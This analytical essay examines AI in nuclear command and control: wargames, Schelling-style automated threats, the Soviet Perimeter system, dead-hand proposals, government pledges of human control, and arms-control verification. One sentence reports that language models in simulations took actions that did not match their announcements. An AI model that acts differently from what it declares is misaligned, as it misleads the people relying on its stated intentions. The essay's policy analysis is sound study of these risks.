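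Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI could ever make a disarming strike possible, a 50 per cent chance that A would get there first, and a 40 per cent chance that A would then attack. B therefore faces a 10 per cent chance of a disarming strike by A. If A's signals lowered B's estimate that A would attack to 20 per cent, the overall danger would fall to 5 per cent. If B would start a preventive war only when the danger exceeded 8 per cent, it would hold back, even though it still did not trust A.

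B can see restraint in A's hardware more easily than in its missile-finding software. B cannot tell whether A has told the program to ignore nuclear launchers, and A could reverse the instruction in minutes. But to attack the launchers, A would also need weapons close enough to hit them before they moved. If A kept such weapons out of range, B could watch for their return and would have some warning if A changed its mind. A would give up some conventional strength to send this signal.

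### When exaggerated claims are believed

Companies exaggerate AI capabilities to sell software, and officials may do the same to win funding or impress a rival. Outsiders have little way to check these claims. A foreign planner who reads that AI has made American targeting many times faster cannot repeat the test, and may decide it is safer to believe the claim.

Claims about civilian AI can have the same effect. Patell and Guest cite Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A company announcement could therefore alarm a foreign military even if no one in the US government meant to send a signal.

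Exaggeration can be deliberate. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a state can reveal part of a capability so that its competitors waste money on defences against something they only partly understand. This may be sensible when competing over aircraft, but it is much riskier if the capability appears to threaten nuclear missiles, because the exaggerating state would face the danger of a mistaken launch without having a tool that could help it in a war.

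### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, explores how these signals might work when machines make some of the decisions. The researchers ran a wargame set in a future East Asia where China was dominant and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance it. All sides had AI and autonomous weapons. RAND's summary does not give the number of players.

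The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, describes the moves in the wargame. Japan and the United States held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to operate autonomously. China only watched at first, but its AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The move bewildered the American side, and the blockade failed.

In a wargame described in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China turned to submarine attacks and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent autonomous aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot them down. Nobody had died until Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China then fired missiles at their fleets, causing more casualties. Wong recalls that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

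In a RAND wargame, players changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. Fearon's theory may explain why, since a government sends a costlier signal by risking its own people than by risking a drone.

The researchers thought escalation least likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting, as on the American and Japanese side. The Chinese side relied more on machine decisions and had more people at risk, a combination the researchers considered the most dangerous. But the more cautious side lost the initiative, and its fleets eventually withdrew.

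RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. Suppose a fleet pulls back 50 km as a concession. An officer who has followed the negotiations might recognise the gesture, while a program trained on ship movements might classify the withdrawal as preparation for a missile attack. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute, warns that a system built to seek tactical advantage could similarly misread a rival's attempt to end a crisis.

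RAND presents this as an implication for deterrence, not as a result of the game. The clearest misunderstanding in the game was the reverse case, in which people failed to understand a blockade that a machine had designed. The game also predates the language models in Payne's simulations, which could reason about a rival's signals even though their own actions often did not match their announcements. A single game without a comparison group can suggest how a crisis might go wrong, but not how often.

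### CSIS's wargame

CSIS ran a more controlled experiment in early 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, was in a territorial dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. Green and Purple both had a second-strike capability. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them identical briefings, except that only one group learned how extensively Purple used AI.

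Purple's moves were fixed in advance, and it escalated in each of the three rounds. It began with a crisis over Orange, then struck an airfield and a naval base there, killing four of Green's military advisers. Finally, it attacked Green's warning radars, satellites and air bases with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear ones.

In the first round, players chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The two groups did not differ significantly in how forceful their choices were on average. However, players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest responses ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Those who did not know chose medium-strength responses more often, 23 times compared with 14, partly to test how Purple would react.

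Both groups sent extra surveillance to the region and sought to calm the crisis through diplomacy. Some players worried that Purple's warning software would mistake the surveillance for preparation to attack. The group that did not know about Purple's AI was particularly keen on direct talks.

The groups differed significantly only in their choice of military response in the third round. Players who knew about Purple's AI favoured limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. The others hit harder with conventional weapons, hoping that a show of strength would end the fighting. The two groups' estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation did not differ significantly.

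CSIS treats this as evidence against the view that AI inherently leads to escalation. The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI. It tested the effect of not knowing how extensive that AI was. With about 15 players per group, it could reliably detect only very large differences, so the other results do not rule out an effect. CSIS acknowledges that the experiment needs more players, including more from outside the United States, and a version in which the rival has no AI.

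Purple's moves were fixed and it never backed down, so the game also could not test whether players would recognise a genuine attempt at de-escalation, or whether Purple's software would have recognised one from them.

The third-round result suggests that secrecy has a drawback that the worked example left out: a rival that knows little about a state's AI may attack harder once fighting starts. The players mainly wanted to know what part software played in Purple's decisions. A government could explain this without revealing how its software recognises a missile launcher, though its rival would still need some way to check the explanation.

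## Automated retaliation as a threat

The players in CSIS's wargame wanted to know how much of Purple's decision-making depended on software. A government could deliberately alarm its rival by announcing that a computer will launch its nuclear weapons without human approval. The government would be replacing decision support with automatic action to make a threat more believable.

### Why a leader might not retaliate

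Decision support leaves a leader free not to retaliate, and a rival can exploit that freedom. Suppose state B destroys state A's missile silos and air bases with nuclear weapons but spares its cities. A still has missile submarines, but if it uses them, B will probably destroy A's cities too. A's leader has a strong reason to break A's promise to retaliate. If B expects this, the promise will not deter it.

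Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when officers asked him to push a launch button in a 1972 exercise, according to a general who was present. History News Network reports that Brezhnev asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. The account shows why a rival might wonder whether he would order a launch in a war, although one man's memory of an exercise can't establish what he would have done.

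A leader may also be unable to retaliate, because the attack has killed them or cut their communications. A deputy with launch authority would solve this problem but might be just as reluctant to retaliate. A computer could solve both problems, because it launches whenever its data match the conditions in its program, even if the result is national suicide.

### Leaving something to chance

A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described a way round this. A state can create a risk of war that it does not fully control, instead of threatening to start a war deliberately. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". People in a rowing boat are unlikely to believe a passenger who threatens to capsize it and drown everyone, but they may take the passenger seriously if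 he starts rocking the boat.

In Schelling's purest example, a state owns a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and a certain result starts a total war. The owner proves to the rival that the box will keep running until the rival gives in, and that nobody can stop it sooner. With a daily risk of 1 per cent, the chance of war reaches 26 per cent after 30 days. The owner never has to choose war, so the rival gains nothing by doubting the owner's nerve. Schelling added that a more automatic mechanism might be less risky, because the rival would have less reason to hold out and prolong the danger.

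False alarms, panic or misunderstandings in a crisis can create a similar risk of war even without an automated retaliation system. Schelling compared the brink of war to a slope that gets steeper, where two people roped together may slip even if neither would jump.

Automated retaliation differs a little from the box, which could start a war on any day. A retaliation system should launch only if the target crosses a line, and then it should launch every time. The outcome is uncertain mainly because the system might misread the evidence or break down.

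### When the target gives in

Let *r* be the risk of nuclear use if the target resists the threat, and *s* the risk if it complies. *D* is the damage that nuclear use would do to the target, and *V* is the value to the target of resisting. Resisting is worth *V* − *r* × *D*, while complying is worth −*s* × *D*. The target therefore yields if

(*r* − *s*) × *D* > *V*

Suppose *V* is 10 and *D* is 100, so the target yields if resisting is more than 10 percentage points riskier than complying. If *r* is 15 per cent and *s* is 2 per cent, the gap is 13 points and the threat works. If the target learns that the system is prone to accidents and raises its estimate of *s* to 8 per cent, the gap shrinks to 7 points and the target resists. A faulty system could also fire if the target resisted, so news of accidents may raise *r* as well, but the threat becomes stronger only if *r* rises more than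 *s*.

Accidents also hurt the state making the threat. Schelling considered a watchdog that bites more innocent passers-by as it becomes readier to bite intruders. Suppose *s*, the chance of war if the target complies, is always one-fifth of *r*, the chance of war if it defies the threat. Suppose also that the threatening state, like the target, values winning at 10 and would suffer 100 in a nuclear war. The target yields only if *r* is above 12.5 per cent. The threatening state expects to gain only if *s* is below 10 per cent, so *r* must be below 50 per cent. A machine that made war certain if the target defied the threat would frighten it into complying, but the 20 per cent accident risk would give the machine's owner an expected loss of 20, twice the value of winning.

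### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union built the best-known system for retaliating without its leaders. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand, but its real name is Perimeter. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a book on Russia's nuclear arsenal, describes the procedure for retaliation when the leadership is out of contact:

1. During a crisis, the supreme commander gives a command centre preliminary permission to retaliate on its own.
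2. Equipment checks whether the centre can still communicate with the supreme commander.
3. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on national territory, for example by recording tremors in the ground.
4. If communications are dead and the sensors have detected explosions, officers at the centre can order a launch with their own codes.
5. Perimeter's command rockets take off and broadcast the order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields.
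6. Missiles in silos can receive the signal and launch without any action by their crews.

American intelligence watched a test of the last two steps on 13 November 1984. As Blair (1993) recounts in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a command rocket flew from the Kapustin Yar test site to within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan. It relayed the launch order to one of them, which flew from its silo to a target area in Kamchatka. The two launches were 40 minutes apart, and at first they looked to American analysts like an ordinary test.

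Humans remained in the system, but how much they could decide is less clear. The designers originally planned a version that the leader could switch on at the first signs of an attack, and that would launch the rockets automatically if no order to stop arrived within a set time. The chapter states that planners rejected this version because they feared nobody would be able to stop it, and that the Soviet Union apparently never deployed it. Blair, who interviewed designers and operators, wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. A team that only follows a checklist is a weak safeguard, since its members would see dead telephone lines and sensor readings and probably have no way to check either.

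Perimeter still had strong protection against false alarms. It required nuclear explosions, broken communications and prior permission, which kept *s* in the condition low. The 1983 warning that Petrov doubted could not have triggered it, because no nuclear weapon had exploded.

But the Soviet government kept the system secret, so it could hardly have raised *r* in American eyes. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes two Soviet veterans, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, who claimed in *Wired* that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who was sure that retaliation would follow even a successful attack on Moscow would have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. This is the best argument that automated retaliation can be stabilising, though it depends on the recollections of people who had worked on the system. According to Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and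 Early Warning Systems* (2019), a Russian general publicly confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Ryabikhin also mentions reports that it now uses AI, but describes them as unconfirmed.

The United States relied on people for the same purpose. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

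North Korea's recent changes are closer to this American practice than to a machine. Under its nuclear policy law, retaliation follows "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack threatens the command system, according to Militarnyi's *North Korea Enshrines Nuclear Retaliation if Kim Jong Un Assassinated*. The revised constitution, which South Korea's government released in May 2026, lets Kim delegate the use of nuclear weapons to a military command, as Bulin reports in *North Korea's constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*. Neither report describes software that launches missiles. "Automatically" seems to mean that officers must retaliate without waiting for an order, though they could still hesitate. The law may be more dangerous than Perimeter in one way, because a threat to the command system is a much looser trigger than a nuclear explosion.

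### A Russian threat over Estonia

The Soviet Perimeter system was designed to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state could also automate a threat to use nuclear weapons first. Such a threat is harder to believe when the target can retaliate. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes it more effective.

Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, he announced that AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO's attack. British and American intelligence confirmed that this system was on. The first two studies showed each person one version. Because the third study had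 a small sample of members of the UK Parliament (MPs), it showed each MP both versions, in random order.

| Effect of automation | Study 1: 800 UK adults | Study 2: about 1,060 UK adults | Study 3: 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO intervenes | Up 12.3 points | Up | About 39% in both versions |
| Perceived chance of accidental use if NATO holds back | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change |
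| Support for intervening | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |

In Study 1, Schwartz and Horowitz told the automated group that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from Study 2 because it might have exaggerated the effect. Automation still made the threat more credible, but it no longer had a significant effect on people's willingness to back down.

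It is unclear whether commitment explains these results. If it does, automation should make people yield by widening the gap between *r* and *s*. In Study 1, the average estimates of both risks rose by about the same amount, so the gap did not widen. Yet the share of people who strongly opposed intervention rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. A general fear of computers with nuclear weapons could explain this better, because it could make people want to avoid the whole confrontation without comparing the two risks.

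The averages don't rule out commitment. Some participants may have raised only their estimate of *r*, and others only their estimate of *s*. Participants may also have left accidents out of their first answer, in which case the accident risk would apply whether or not NATO intervened, and the true gap would have widened by about 12 points. The paper's appendix also reports a statistical link between credibility and support for intervening. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, because a frightened person might both give a higher probability of nuclear use and oppose intervening.

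Commitment is a weaker explanation for the MPs' responses, because their support for intervening fell while neither of their risk estimates changed significantly. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Another possibility is that *D* went up. The question was about the use of at least one weapon, and an MP might expect Putin to stop after one but doubt that a machine would.

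An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some participants that the automated system is thoroughly tested and others that it is prone to errors. The tested system should be the more effective threat if commitment matters most, but the faulty one might work as well or better if fear matters most. The difference would matter to a government considering such a threat, because fear of an unfamiliar machine may fade as people get used to it.

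The studies also removed the main practical obstacle, proving that the system is on, by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a real government would struggle to prove this. It would not want to share the code, and it would have a reason to bluff, since bluffing could bring the advantage without the danger. A rival might not need to be certain, but the effects in the studies were modest even with confirmation. Between 42 and 47 per cent of the public in Study 1 still supported intervening.

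### The case for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States might need an automated system because new weapons leave too little time to respond. They cited an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch, and warned that stealthy cruise missiles could destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected them. They considered three other options: building forces that could better survive a first strike, striking first if intelligence indicated a coming attack, or putting American missiles close enough to rivals to threaten them equally. The fourth was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose from responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces.

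This system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, whereas Perimeter waited for explosions and left the launch to officers. It would therefore be exposed to the kind of false alarm that Petrov faced.

Lowther and McGiffin revised the proposal five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024). Each new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president whichever of these responses best fitted the attack under way. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary, in the hope of encouraging restraint. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and people would intervene if the algorithms disagreed.

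This version better addresses the problem of a hurried president. Presidents do not take part in the regular exercises, so they would first face the decision in a real attack. A choice made calmly in peacetime might well be wiser than one made in six minutes. But a president could rehearse and choose in advance without an automatic mode, so this is mostly an argument for preparation. A president choosing in peacetime also can't account for everything that happens later, such as a message from the adversary that the launch was a mistake.

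Agreement between algorithms, like agreement between warning sensors, gives less protection if they share a fault. Suppose three programs each wrongly report an attack on 1 day in 100. All three will be wrong together on one day in a million if their errors are independent, but on about one day in 1,000 if a tenth of each program's errors come from a shared fault. People would also have to resolve any disagreement between the programs within a few minutes, and that short deadline is the supposed reason for automating.

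Schwartz and Horowitz also warn that hackers could trigger or disable an automated system. They recommend more survivable nuclear forces instead, which was Lowther and McGiffin's first alternative. This seems the stronger position for the United States. Its submarines at sea can retaliate after an attack, so a rival already has good reason to think *r* is high. Automation could raise *r* only a little, while any increase in *s* would be a new danger. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that submarines are useless if no order reaches them, but better communications or a deputy with authority to retaliate would address that without requiring a computer to launch on warning.

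### Automation that nobody chose

A state can come close to a dead hand without building one. Suppose a country plans to launch on warning, and its software recommends a launch when it detects an attack. In a crisis there is a 1 per cent chance that it does so by mistake. If people would catch 95 per cent of such mistakes, the risk of a mistaken launch is 0.05 per cent. If they would catch only 20 per cent, the risk is 0.8 per cent, nearly as high as the 1 per cent risk from a fully automatic system. More generally, if *f* is the chance of a mistaken recommendation and *h* is the chance that people stop it, the risk is

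*f* × (1 − *h*)

Many small decisions can reduce *h*. A new missile may leave the leader fewer minutes to decide, a budget cut may remove the analysts who checked the raw data, and a redesigned screen may put the launch option first. Years without a false alarm may also encourage automation bias. Each change could seem reasonable by itself. Because the leader would still give the order, even a sincere pledge to keep a human in charge of launch decisions would not necessarily prevent *h* from falling.

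Russia's early warning system shows how people can lose influence before the final decision. Ryabikhin writes that the designers of the Oko satellite system planned a visual channel alongside the automatic one, so that an operator could help judge whether missiles were coming. They later dropped it, arguing that experts had written and tested the algorithm, while operators had less training and might be affected by their emotions. The system now changes the threat level automatically. An operator can dispute a warning and ask for it to go no further, but only after the software has issued it.

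Russia's leader still decides whether to launch, but would have only a few minutes to do so in a surprise attack. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, automation also restrained Soviet leaders. The supreme commander could not issue a launch order until the warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, the supreme commander and the defence minister would both have had to order staff to create the signal by hand. This requirement prevented an impulsive launch, but it could also make a false alarm more dangerous, because the signal unlocked the means to respond.

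The drift is not inevitable. The Israeli personnel in the targeting experiments were sceptical of machine advice. A military can also estimate *h* by inserting false recommendations into drills and counting how many the crews reject. Without such tests, a government might not notice that *h* had fallen. It would then have much of the accident risk of a dead hand without the added credibility, because rivals would still believe its leader might refuse to launch.

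## What governments have promised about human control

Some governments' promises of human control cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others extend to the warnings and advice behind it. If a leader orders a launch with seven minutes to decide, misleading information on screen and no other source of advice, a human has still made the decision. That would satisfy the narrower promises but might not satisfy the broader ones.

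### From the launch decision to the whole system

On 16 November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording appears in UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The promise covers only the decision, the fifth of the six stages from sensor to order. Either country could let software detect an attack, assess it and rank the responses without breaking the promise, as long as a person then chose one.

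France and Britain have promised more than the United States and China have jointly. They say they will keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons. US policy similarly requires a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president, so it is broader than the policy the United States shares with China.

The broader wording still lets a government limit human control. Suppose a program combines reports from 50 sensors and concludes that an attack has begun, and an officer confirms this with one click. The officer is involved but has controlled very little. If the government does not regard combining the reports as "critical", it could remove the officer from this step and still comply with the wording.

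The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 protects "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Read literally, this covers the steps that follow a decision, such as authenticating the order and launching the missiles. The wording implies that the president makes the decision, but it does not mention the warnings or options presented to the president beforehand. Congress wrote the provision as a statement of policy, which sets out a principle without banning any particular system.

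India's 2003 statement reserves the decision to a political council but does not deal with AI. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds a newer commitment to human judgement in India's 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. China's call for human control over "relevant weapon systems" does not specify whether these include warning computers. Russia's delegate calls such declarations speculative until states agree on what the terms mean (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

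Resolution 80/23, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025, has the widest scope, because it applies to entire NC3 systems.

| Text | Warning and assessment | Options | Decision | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | No | No | Yes | No |
| French and British pledge | If "critical" | If "critical" | Yes | If "critical" |
| US defence act, fiscal year 2025 | No | No | Assumed | Yes |
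| India's 2003 statement | No | No | Yes | No |
| Resolution 80/23 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A pledge that covers only the decision is still useful because it rules out a fully automatic dead hand and everyone can understand it. But it doesn't make people more likely to reject a mistaken recommendation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, similarly says it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders relied on AI-generated assessments or had so little time that they needed AI to keep up.

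### Resolution 80/23

Mexico proposed the resolution, which is not legally binding. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this control into practice, and to affirm that their systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asked states to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures, and it put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session. Mexico's delegate stressed that the text created no new body and had no effect on the budget.

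The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution, although several had already promised human control.

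The difference in scope may explain part of this. A government could sincerely intend to leave the launch decision to a person and still want software to run parts of its warning system with little supervision. But that is an inference from the texts, and the governments gave other reasons.

RSIS reports that the United States, Britain and France said they could not support the resolution because it did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3. That is a fair description, since the preamble warns of hallucinations, malfunctions and shorter response times, while the benefits it mentions are all tied to nuclear disarmament. Some supporters had the same complaint. Australia wanted more balance, and Switzerland's delegate says in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that the text could have better highlighted how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained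 over the balance between risks and opportunities. But nothing in the resolution would stop a state from using better warning software under human oversight, so the complaint is a better reason for abstaining, as Japan did, than for voting against the resolution.

Russia argued that states should discuss AI in nuclear command as part of strategic stability, mainly among nuclear-armed states. It also called the resolution premature because states had not agreed on definitions of AI or human control. The lack of definitions is a real problem, because the request to publish policies covers much of the existing warning system if rule-based programs count as AI, but may cover very little if they don't. However, the resolution Russia voted against also asked states to work out common understandings, which is one way to get those definitions.

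The United States also objected to the UN's role. In its *Explanation of vote* on a separate resolution about military AI in general, it promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Klare (2025) points out in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the Biden administration had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. Hostility to the UN's involvement probably influenced the American vote on the nuclear text too. It doesn't explain the French and British votes well, because neither country opposed the general resolution or abstained on it.

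China's reasons for abstaining were similar to those of the other nuclear powers, according to RSIS. Pakistan objected that the text left out risks beyond NC3 and overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their command systems and what they disclose. A state with a small arsenal might reasonably fear that describing its command system would help an attacker, though the Assembly had made such disclosure voluntary and subject to national security. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists no explanation of vote from Israel or North Korea.

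RSIS suspects that the nuclear powers also wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. That would help explain why, when paragraphs were voted on separately, eight states opposed one that only put the subject on the 2026 agenda. But a dislike of repeated debates could explain some of that opposition, since the United States had asked the sponsors of annual nuclear resolutions to introduce them every two or three years instead.

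### Talks in 2026

UN members discussed military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, in the first such meeting under UN auspices (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The exchange was informal and covered all military uses, so it could not settle what human control means for nuclear weapons.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned about the use of AI and other new technologies in nuclear command. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB, also reports that 26 countries that had signed but not ratified the treaty attended, along with 46 observers. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The call is evidence that many governments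 want a common rule, but none of the countries that made it has nuclear weapons.

Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the nuclear-armed states had not held sustained discussions on how each would put human control into practice, and that they had no agreed definition of it. This weakens Russia's argument for leaving the subject to those states. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Kimball criticises the Trump administration for failing to engage constructively with either Russia or China since then. But the administration's delegate told the UN in November 2025 that Russia and China had not taken part in meaningful arms control.

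Kimball urged Trump and Xi to use a summit due in Washington that month to start talks on AI in nuclear systems. He also proposed technical discussions on "firebreaks", automated barriers that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Such barriers would be more specific than the 2024 statement, because engineers would have to identify which actions the software must never take.

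### Steps a state can take alone

A government can make its own nuclear command safer without waiting for its rivals. This can also strengthen deterrence, because a rival has more reason to hold back if it is less likely to be struck by mistake. But a precaution might also make retaliation after a real attack less certain.

Fail-safe reviews would probably weaken retaliation the least. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks on whether nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Reviewers could trace a warning back through neighbouring intelligence systems and identify any AI that had influenced it. They could also find faults that would block a genuine order, and fixing those faults would make retaliation more reliable.

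AI makes the reviewers' work harder. In the past they could assume that equipment behaved largely as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that both assumptions may no longer hold. Software also changes quickly. If a supplier updates a model twice a year, a review held every five years will miss most versions. Reviewing each major update would be safer but would take more time from the few specialists who understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI. The government would also have to give outsiders access to its secrets, and a leaked report could show a rival where to attack.

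A risk assessment takes place before a tool enters the command system. The Federation of American Scientists wants US defence and nuclear agencies to write a common standard for these assessments. Testers would use data from the setting where a model will work to measure how often it invents information, and they would stage attacks on the software and its operators. The rules would be stricter for a warning system than for a program that models the ageing of warheads.

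The earlier example of mistaken launch recommendations shows why testers need to include the operators. The software was wrong in 1 per cent of crises and people caught 95 per cent of its mistakes, so a mistake went uncaught in 0.05 per cent of crises. If a new program makes half as many mistakes, but the crew trusts it more and catches only 80 per cent of them, that figure doubles to 0.1 per cent. Testers who examined only the program would have recommended it because it makes fewer mistakes.

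The main drawback of an assessment is delay. If the new tool is better, the old system's false alarms continue during testing. But an assessment might reveal that an enemy had tampered with the training data to hide certain missiles, and discovering this would protect deterrence as well as safety.

States can also keep a separate warning channel that carries satellite and radar readings to the crews without passing through the AI. Direct readings helped American officers identify the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. A second channel needs its own equipment and trained staff, and comparing the two channels takes time. Adding one can also delay or prevent a response to a real attack. If each channel detects 99 per cent of attacks, their failures are independent and the government launches only when both report an attack, it will respond in time to about 98 per cent of attacks. An enemy could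 lower that figure by jamming one channel.

That loss matters much less to a state that can retaliate after the warheads land. Such a state could go further and stop planning to decide within minutes, as Kimball recommends. Suppose a state has 400 warheads in silos and 600 on submarines at sea. If it waits and an attack destroys 90 per cent of the silo-based warheads, it still has 640. If 300 are enough to deter its rival, it can wait. A state with 100 warheads in silos and none at sea would have only 10 left after the same attack, so it would first have to build submarines, mobile launchers or many more silos. That could take decades and cost far more than any review or assessment.

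A would still need communications that could survive the attack and a deputy who could give the order if the leader were dead. It would also lose the deterrent value that Chambers and colleagues see in the option of a prompt launch. For a state with plenty of submarines, the change still looks worthwhile. A false alarm could no longer lead directly to a launch, and leaders would have less reason to rely on AI just to save a few minutes. A would gain this safety as soon as it changed its plans, but its rival could not see the change and might go on preparing for a launch within minutes.

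## How limits on military software could be verified

If state A stopped planning to launch on warning, state B would want a reliable way to verify the change. The United States and Russia spent decades learning to verify limits on missiles. Their methods worked largely because missiles are big, expensive and slow to build, and software is often none of these.

### What inspectors counted under New START

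New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that each side told the other where its missiles were and how many warheads each one carried. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier. Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its Votkinsk factory, which gave American satellites a chance to track it. According to the US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation (2010), the treaty also barred interference with the satellites and other remote sensors that each side used for monitoring.

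Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year at short notice, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, the casings that each hold one warhead. The host could cover the vehicles to hide their design, as long as the number remained clear. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START* reports that both sides used all 18 inspections in the treaty's first year and exchanged 1,800 notifications.

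The ten inspections did not need to cover all of the hundreds of missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* describes the aim for Russia's mobile missiles as detecting "any militarily significant breach". Suppose a country had secretly put one extra warhead on 20 of its 200 missiles. Inspectors checking ten missiles at random each year would have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding a violation in one year and a 96 per cent chance within three. The country would have run that risk to add only 20 warheads to its 1,550.

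Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later.

### Why these checks fail for software

| What the checks relied on | Missiles | Decision-support software |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | A factory has to build each one | Anyone with the files can make a thousand copies in minutes |
| Known sites | Silos, bases and factories | Any suitable computer |
| Satellites | Can photograph silos and bases | Can photograph a data centre, but not what runs inside it |
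| Slow change | Removing a warhead takes a crew and special equipment | An operator can replace a program overnight and restore it the next day |

Even an accurate count of copies would be of little use, because one copy in a national warning centre could matter more than a thousand in training schools. Inspectors would need to know what the program does.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat. They cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside, so inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell them apart. Researchers can study the inner workings of an AI model, but they have no test of its future behaviour that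 experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

Software has to run on a machine and act through other equipment, so inspectors can start with its physical surroundings. They can visit a known command centre, trace the cables between a computer and the launch equipment, and watch the crew at work.

### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections intrusive enough to expose cheating may also expose weaknesses the inspecting state could exploit in a war. So a government would be unlikely to sign an agreement that let foreign inspectors into every command centre at any hour.

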